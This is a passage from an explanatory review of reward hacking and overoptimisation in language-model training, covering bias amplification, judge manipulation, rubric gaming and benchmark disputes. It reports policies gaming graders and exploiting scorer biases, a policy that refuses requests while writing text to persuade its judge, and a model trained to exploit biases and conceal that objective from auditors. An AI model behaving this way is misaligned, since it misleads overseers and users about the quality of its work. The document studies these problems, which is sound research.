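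The kind of error matters as well as the number. Wen and colleagues consider a simple model in which the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let d be the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, d points of true reward, and their formula for ranking accuracy simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

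An accuracy of 75% gives d = 0.5, so half of each gain in score is real, and at 90% about nine-tenths is. In this model, accuracy alone determines that fraction, and harder optimisation never lowers the true reward. Their experiments did not always match the model. When one reward model supplied the true reward, quality hardly fell as selection became stricter, but with another it fell for nearly all the substitute reward models, including some of similar accuracy.

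A surface-feature bias breaks the assumption that a reward model's errors are independent noise. Suppose two reward models both have 75% ranking accuracy, but one makes scattered mistakes while the other makes most of its mistakes by favouring longer answers. A policy can't easily learn to exploit the scattered mistakes, but it can learn to make every answer longer. If the bias concerns a feature that is absent from the test pairs, the biased model may even look more accurate than the other.

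The effect of the underlying language model is harder to explain. Reward models favour text from their own base model, so a mismatched one might push the policy towards a style the policy cannot easily reproduce, but Malik and colleagues did not test this. They repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the gap remained. They also cite research showing that a reward model, however accurate, can train a policy poorly if it gives the policy's own answers nearly equal scores. Measuring ranking accuracy on other models' answers would not reveal this problem.

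Malik and colleagues' PPO results may also understate the differences between reward models, because they report each policy at its best point during training and leave out any later decline. For developers who plan to use PPO, they recommend training a model from the policy's own family with the data and method used for a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

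## How does optimisation turn a small preference into normal behaviour?

A preference that hardly affects a reward model's benchmark score can still decide what an optimised policy writes. A constructed example shows the arithmetic.

### A phrase that ends one response in fifty

Suppose a policy ends 2% of its responses with a stock phrase, and these responses are no better or worse than the others. The reward model gives the phrase a bonus that outweighs every other difference between two responses. When both responses contain the phrase, or neither does, the reward model picks the better one 80% of the time.

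In a random pair, the chance that exactly one response contains the phrase is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92%. The reward model always picks that response, and it is right half the time because the phrase has nothing to do with quality. Its accuracy over all pairs is therefore

0.9608 × 80% + 0.0392 × 50% = 78.8%.

The bias lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. On a benchmark of 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a tester could easily mistake the drop for chance. If no test pair contains the phrase, accuracy stays at 80%.

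Real benchmarks can be just as uninformative about a feature. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that less than 1.5% of the pairs in each section of RewardBench have bold type in only one of the two answers.

Best-of-n selection returns the phrase whenever at least one of the n candidates contains it. The chance that none does is 0.98^n, so the phrase appears in a fraction 1 − 0.98^n of the selected responses. The table also shows the true quality of those responses, in standard deviations above the policy's average. The quality figures assume that quality is normally distributed and that the reward model's other errors are independent noise, as in the model Wen and colleagues used.

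| n | Selected responses with the phrase | Average quality | Average quality if the phrase earned no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 27.6% | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| 64 | 72.6% | 0.73 | 1.90 |
| 256 | 99.4% | 0.90 | 2.28 |

Quality rises at first, then falls between n = 16 and n = 64. At n = 64, 36% of prompts have exactly one candidate that contains the phrase, and that candidate wins however bad it is. Quality recovers a little by n = 256, when about five candidates contain the phrase and the reward model can choose among them, but the developer has to generate 256 responses to get roughly the best of five.

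Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs a finite bonus, b. At the optimum, each response's probability grows by a factor of exp(score/β), as described earlier. The part of this factor that comes from quality has the same average for responses with and without the phrase, so it cancels when one group is divided by the other. Only the bonus remains:

new odds of the phrase = old odds × exp(b/β).

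The old odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. If b/β is 4, the multiplier is 54.6 and the new odds are 1.11, so 52.7% of responses contain the phrase. If b/β is 6, the multiplier is 403, the odds are 8.23 and the share is 89.2%. These ratios do not require a large bonus. Wang and colleagues measured about 0.9 points for "Hope this helps!" on Python answers, which gives a ratio of 4 at β = 0.225 and 6 at β = 0.15.

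The phrase does not lower quality in this case, because the same cancellation leaves the distribution of quality unchanged for any given β. Users would see the phrase in nine responses out of ten, but tests of correctness would not detect a problem. The KL penalty also does little to discourage the phrase. Even a policy that always used it would have a KL divergence of only ln 50, or 3.9, from the phrase alone, which is less than the 4.5 for best-of-256 selection.

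*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that modern post-training pipelines optimise objectives that have this exponential solution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses RLHF in the same way and shows that it can amplify a misspecified reward.

### How true quality rises and then falls

A real reward model has many flaws at once. Gao and colleagues measured their combined effect in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 series. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, instead of human judges and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold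 score rose and then fell.

Two simple formulas fitted the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − c·log d).

The constant a describes the initial gain, and c how quickly further optimisation erodes it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a/c − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

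With larger proxy reward models, the gold score peaked later and higher, because c fell smoothly as the proxy grew and, in reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about today's much larger policies.

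Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. They suggest, for example, that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

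The gold score can reveal only some biases. If the gold model shares a bias with the proxy, exploiting that bias looks like an improvement. The experiment also leaves out human error, because the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. And if a policy picks up a phrase that the gold model neither rewards nor penalises, the gold score curve does not change.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it only made the policy stop sooner. The gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

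*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and shows mathematically that whether such a penalty can protect true quality depends on how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose a policy could raise its average reward by one point without improving its answers. It could write one response in every 100 whose reward is too high by more than 100 points, or one in every 1,000 whose reward is too high by more than 1,000. If the reference policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, the first option has a KL divergence of about 0.08 and the second about 0.013. The divergence keeps shrinking as the errors become rarer and larger, so even a severe KL penalty cannot rule out a policy that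 earns a high reward for responses of ordinary quality. If the chance is e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the divergences are about 0.94 and 0.99, so making the errors rarer and larger does not reduce the divergence. Even with heavy tails, training might not find these policies.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. The stock phrase meets both conditions on the error because its bonus is bounded and unrelated to quality. The theorem is therefore consistent with the constructed example, where quality improves and the phrase spreads to nearly every response.

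Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored very highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. The search was not exhaustive, and a stronger one might find worse cases.

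The independence condition is harder to meet. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, so it looks unbiased. Yet the highest scores go overwhelmingly to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, and selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality, not heavy tails, probably explains the declines Gao and colleagues saw.

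A KL penalty can still help. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared RLHF with a KL penalty to a method that did not use the starting policy as a reference. At 2.8 billion parameters, the method without a reference overoptimised rapidly at higher learning rates, while training with the penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times the rates the other method required. Tightening PPO's limit on each update did not replace the penalty. The safe KL divergence also varied with the model. Divergences that accompanied severe overoptimisation at 2.8 billion parameters did not cause an immediate collapse at 1 billion or 6.9 billion, so a developer cannot simply copy a limit from one policy to another.

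According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

### From a few hundred pairs to a formatting habit

Zhang and colleagues traced a surface preference from the training data through the reward model to the policy. They began with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every response that contained the format under test. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in bold type or a list, and labelled the formatted one as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs of this kind.

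| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold type | Prefers a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and about 500 created a strong preference for bold type. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the first small increase for bold could be chance, but the larger ones could not. So few pairs probably sufficed because only the format could account for their labels, and no examples in the rest of the data contradicted this pattern. In ordinary data, where formatted answers win some comparisons and lose others, 500 pairs might have much less effect.

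Such preferences also arise without deliberate tampering. When Zhang and colleagues tested existing models on pairs of responses that differed only in format, the reward model FsfairX-Llama-3-8B chose bold type in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in 15%. Skywork's critic model, which compares responses in words, chose bold type in 99% and emojis in 97%.

The main training runs used a reward model whose data included 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The finding that less than 1% of biased data is enough therefore applies to the reward models in the table, not to these policies, which were trained using a reward model with somewhat more biased data. The starting policy was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, before any preference training.

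| Policy | Responses with bold type | Responses with a list | Grade-school mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

A model can learn to add bold type much more easily than it can learn to write better programs. After three rounds of DPO, bold type was about 70 times as common as before, while mathematics scores had improved by 3.6 points and coding scores had hardly changed.

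One-round and three-round DPO used the same total number of prompts, but in the three-round version the policy wrote new responses after each round and the reward model scored them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stronger habit to this continued exploration. They also reset the reference policy at the start of each round, so the odds multiplier applies again to a policy that has already shifted. In the constructed example with b/β = 2, the stock phrase would go from 2% of responses to 13.1% after one round, 52.7% after two and 89.2% after three. A KL penalty that looks adequate within each round can thus allow a large change overall.

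Best-of-n had a smaller effect, partly because these tests used a different version of Llama 3 that already formatted heavily. With the same reward model, the share of responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with reward models trained without the added pairs.

The table does not show how much of the increase the added pairs caused, because it does not include a policy trained from the same starting point against a reward model without them. The added pairs make the cause easy to identify, but an earlier project suggests that a policy can develop the habit without them. In that project, some of the same researchers applied iterative DPO to the same starting policy, using a reward model trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data, and the resulting policy used bold type in 41.5% of its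 responses.

### A verbal habit in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar process that produced a habit visible to millions of people: the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the mentions were mostly in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent per response as elsewhere.

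OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher. The developers wanted to reward playful language, but some of the playful examples happened to mention these creatures.

The habit also spread to responses written without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions there rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with the instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy writes the word more often, developers reuse some of its outputs as training examples, and the next model learns the word from them. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many such outputs, and that model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4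 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

This product investigation was not a controlled experiment, so other changes between models may have contributed. But it shows that if developers train the next model on the policy's outputs, the next reference policy starts with a higher rate of the habit, and removing the reward does not bring the rate back down. The formula for a single training run leaves out this effect.

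### Policies that aim at the scorer

In all these cases the policy already produced the rewarded feature occasionally. An extremely rare feature can stay rare after optimisation. At b/β = 6, a phrase that the reference policy writes once in a million responses appears in only about 0.04% of the optimised policy's responses. A policy with information about what reward models favour would not face this limit, because it could produce a feature that training had never rewarded.

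Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a policy at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wrote a list of 52 fictional reward-model biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, company memos and abstracts that described the biases as real findings. Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. They held back the other five and removed examples in which those might have applied.

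After training on the invented documents alone, the model exploited the biases about as rarely as before. Once the researchers began rewarding it for exploiting 47 of them, it exploited both those and the five held-out biases much more often. In another test, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. It learned to adopt the new preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to other judges, such as mathematicians, so it had learned more than 47 separate habits.

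Models that were not trained on the invented documents showed these behaviours much less, so knowledge of the biases was an important part of the cause. Developers do not normally train a model on a list of scoring errors and then reward it for using them. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a general strategy of doing whatever the scorer rewards, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

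The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not find it after more than 70 hours of combined work. This is discouraging for anyone trying to predict which surface features a policy will adopt, because observing many odd habits did not reveal their common cause.

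*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., December 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. With DPO in place of reinforcement learning, the model again exploited held-out biases more often. Training only on high-scoring examples made it exploit them less often, perhaps because some of the examples showed the model not using a bias when it could have. The result for biases introduced in a news article was much weaker. The Llama model favoured reward models' supposed preferences only slightly more than other judges', with largely overlapping confidence intervals, whereas for Claude 3.5 Haiku this difference had grown by 11 percentage points during training. The evidence is therefore stronger for biases that a model learned about in training than for those it reads about in a prompt.

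OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have since looked for the same strategy in models not built to use it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies use the style shows how far the model follows the grader rather than the other authority.

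This gap tended to grow across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to earn reward by cheating on tasks. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

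*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical toy model, offers a possible reason for such growth: reasoning about what earns reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training covers a sufficiently diverse set of tasks. Such reasoning could help with every task, whereas a preference for chocolate helps only with recipes.

Højmark and colleagues found the same dependence on the grader in tests of honesty. They told one copy of a model that graders reward finishing a task at any cost, and another copy that graders reward admitting failure. The belief made little difference to an early version of o3 but a large difference to a late version, which had to choose between breaking a promise to its supervisor and leaving a coding task unfinished.

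## Can the same biases raise a policy's own benchmark score?

Unlike reward-model leaderboards, some benchmarks rank the policies themselves. Each policy answers the same prompts, and an LLM judge or a person compares its answers with another model's. A policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Such a benchmark ought to show when a policy has learned habits that don't improve its answers, but it can't if its grader also favours those habits.

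Suppose training against a reward model teaches a policy to put headings in every answer but makes the answers slightly worse, by 0.5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. A grader that ignores headings would choose the new answers over the old ones 38% of the time. A grader that gives headings a bonus of 0.9 points would choose them 60% of the time. If the benchmark uses the second grader, its scores and the reward model's would both improve. This agreement is weak evidence of quality, because a shared preference for headings can produce it as easily as better answers can.

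A policy can exploit such a preference without any training. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers also written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told several models to be either as detailed or as concise as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was told to be detailed and 22.9% when it was told to be concise. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

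### Formatting that made wrong answers pass

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case in which layout seems to have swayed even a grader that only had to check answers against a key. Su was training four language models on four mixtures of rewards for another project. One reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to HotpotQA questions with the correct answers. Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HotpotQA alone, judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95% after some 400 steps. SimpleQA was not in the training data, but GPT-4o graded that test too.

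On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, although only 6.7% contained the reference answer. For the untrained model, GPT-4o marked 5.3% correct and 8.0% contained the reference answer, so the policy had apparently learned no new facts. However, the layout of its answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headers and 55% had a fabricated "Key context" section, while no other run exceeded 22% for headers or 13% for the section. GPT-4o gave nearly the same total when Su repeated the grading five times, which rules out a single unlucky grading run. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of the training curve.

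Su then asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their content. Judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points, and by up to 17 when a second model did the reformatting. This is good evidence that layout affects the grade, but the reformatter may have corrected some answers. Counting how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer would test this, but Su does not report that count.

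Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem again in many further runs. The problem appeared in only one of the first 16 runs, so another 16 would be free of it by luck about a third of the time. The new prompt looks like an improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many further runs there were.

### A second judge with the same weakness

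Using a different judge for the benchmark does not help if both judges can be fooled in the same way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as true quality, much as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then trained policies against these judges. Some judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from gpt-oss-120b's.

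Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges overoptimised in the familiar way. The training judge's score approached 9 while gpt-oss-120b's score fell, and a KL penalty did not prevent this. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these successful policies, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy consistently declined the user's request and added text designed to persuade the judge that declining was correct. This manipulates the judge rather than exploiting a surface feature such as length, but it misleads a benchmark in the same way if the benchmark's grader has the same weakness.

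Arena-Hard-V2 did have a grader with that weakness. This benchmark uses different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in pairs. In creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter policy won 89.6% of comparisons with the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the models listed, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and o4-mini 79.8%. On hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. But a second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

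The result has limits. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the same outputs might not get high scores from another developer's judge. However, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect this pattern even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times to warn about it.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers did not predict how the judge would perform in training. The table gives this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

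| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's final score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |

The last two judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally often, but only the one that had copied its reasoning produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. A plausible explanation is that this smaller judge also picked up gpt-oss-120b's errors, so policies that learned to exploit those errors got high scores from both.

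*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common check for exploitation. It grades a policy during training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap between the two scores as the sign of reward hacking. An advantage of this check is that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove that signal. But the two scores rose together in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so the absence of a growing gap offers little reassurance, though a growing gap is still a reason for concern.

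### Correct grading against an incomplete rubric

In medicine and science, developers increasingly replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. An LLM judge, called the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria as a share of the total. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The verifier may give credit for a criterion the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even though the verifier applies it correctly.

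To measure the first failure, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

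| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise with the weak verifier could occur without exploitation, because random grading errors make up more of the newly credited criteria as real improvement slows. But random errors would not keep raising the total reward, and the weak verifier's reward kept climbing after the panel's levelled off.

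The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted responses that met only part of a requirement, treated implied content as stated, or gave credit for being on the right topic. If these errors are common to LLM judges, a benchmark with a different LLM judge will share some of them.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They sample responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Over the four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weak verifier it stopped shrinking midway through training. However, the check can't detect flaws in the rubric, because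 it assumes the rubric is correct.

The researchers had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

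The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting element, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it might mislead. Under these rubrics, a policy can score higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain a policy with the rubric weights changed.

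The ratings from judges without a rubric are not conclusive evidence of quality either. Those judges rated conciseness as a separate item, which may have drawn their attention to length. But LLM judges more often favour long answers, and that bias does not explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones.

The same imbalance can carry over into a benchmark. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so the benchmark did reflect the verifier's errors. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end. Yet 76.1% of HealthBench's weight also rewards the presence of listed content, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without a rubric disagreed with its rubrics in the same way. A rising HealthBench score is therefore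 better evidence that a policy covers more of what physicians listed than that its answers are better overall.

### Human votes and the Llama 4 dispute

People have surface preferences too. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, added four style features to that model:

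P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + effect of the style differences).

The features were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. A regression on the votes estimated a coefficient for each feature together with the models' strengths, and the ranking used only the strengths. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. If one unit of the normalised feature is one standard deviation, one standard deviation of extra length raises a 50% chance of winning to about 56%. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length, so most of the apparent advantage of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

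These modest effects were enough to reorder closely matched models. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top two models kept their places.

The dispute over Llama 4 began on 5 April 2025, when Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Developers could download only a different version. Three days later, the site's operator, by then called LMArena, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to add the downloadable version and update its policies.

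The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the variant's answers in those comparisons were longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often used emoticons. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. The rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. Meta's clearest fault was advertising one model with another model's score.

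Later that month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena, extended style control to tone and emojis. They found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that the experimental Llama 4 variant fell in the ranking when they adjusted for style and sentiment together. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own (−0.004), so the variant's emojis, its most conspicuous feature, may not have been what won it votes.

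A developer can also find a popular style by testing many variants. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

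In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 prompts and an LLM judge, so its results are weak evidence about human votes. LMArena also estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 rating points, enough to raise the chance of winning an even contest to 51.6%, and that fresh votes then remove the advantage. This answers the charge that developers benefit from lucky scores but does not address style. If a variant wins votes with a cheerful tone, new voters will probably favour that tone too, and the advantage will last.

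### What length and style controls leave open

Controls work well on the feature they were designed for. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to AlpacaEval's results with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length difference to zero. Before this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena votes were not adjusted for length, so the improvement suggests that the LLM judge favoured length more than people did.

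The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's poor answers down to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When the researchers tried this with GPT-4's answers, the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

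The adjusted score can also mislead for a model that wasn't optimised to exploit the benchmark. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model. If a policy always writes much more than the baseline, there are no data on its performance at equal length, so the adjusted score is an extrapolation.

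A regression also cannot separate length from the useful content that comes with it. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. Controlling for length may then penalise a model for explaining its work. A regression with a single coefficient for each feature also treats that feature's effect as the same on every prompt, so it would miss most of a preference that changes with the topic, as the preference for triple spaces did.

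The main limitation of a control is that it covers only the features someone thought to include. The Llama policy scored 90.8% and 86.2% on Arena-Hard-V2 with style control switched on, because its outputs manipulated the judge in ways that counts of words or headers don't capture. Arena keeps adding corrections to its own model for this reason. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began to correct for two newly observed biases in one type of vote: an advantage for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

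### Do users simply want the style?

One reply is that a style people vote for is part of what makes an answer good. LMArena made this argument in a 2025 statement quoted by The Decoder, which called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. The argument has some force for layout and tone, because headings help readers find things and many people enjoy a friendly answer. An adjusted ranking that ignored all of this would be a poor guide to which chatbot people will enjoy using.

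The argument does not extend to the worst cases, where the LLM judge was not reflecting human taste. Nobody wants a wrong answer to a factual question to get past the grader because it has a heading, or a refusal with a justification instead of the story they asked for. The medical policy is less clear-cut, since some patients may well value a more complete answer, but few would knowingly accept less accuracy in exchange.

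Even real votes show only which of two answers a person preferred at the time. The voter often can't check the facts and sees a chatbot's habits only once or twice. An opening that seems warm in a single comparison may become tiresome with daily use. A win rate also averages over people who want different things, so a style that wins 56% of comparisons may still annoy a large minority.

A more direct test would keep an answer's content fixed, vary its style at random, and measure whether people understood it, found its errors and came back to the same chatbot. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and layout. Arena has since begun to measure use as well as preference. Its leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to ask again.

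## How can a known bias be reduced, and at what cost?

A developer who knows that a reward model favours length or Markdown can change the preference pairs used to train it, edit its internal activations, or adjust the score it outputs. Researchers have reduced measured biases with each of these methods, but several of the fixes also removed preferences that people share or replaced a bias with its opposite.

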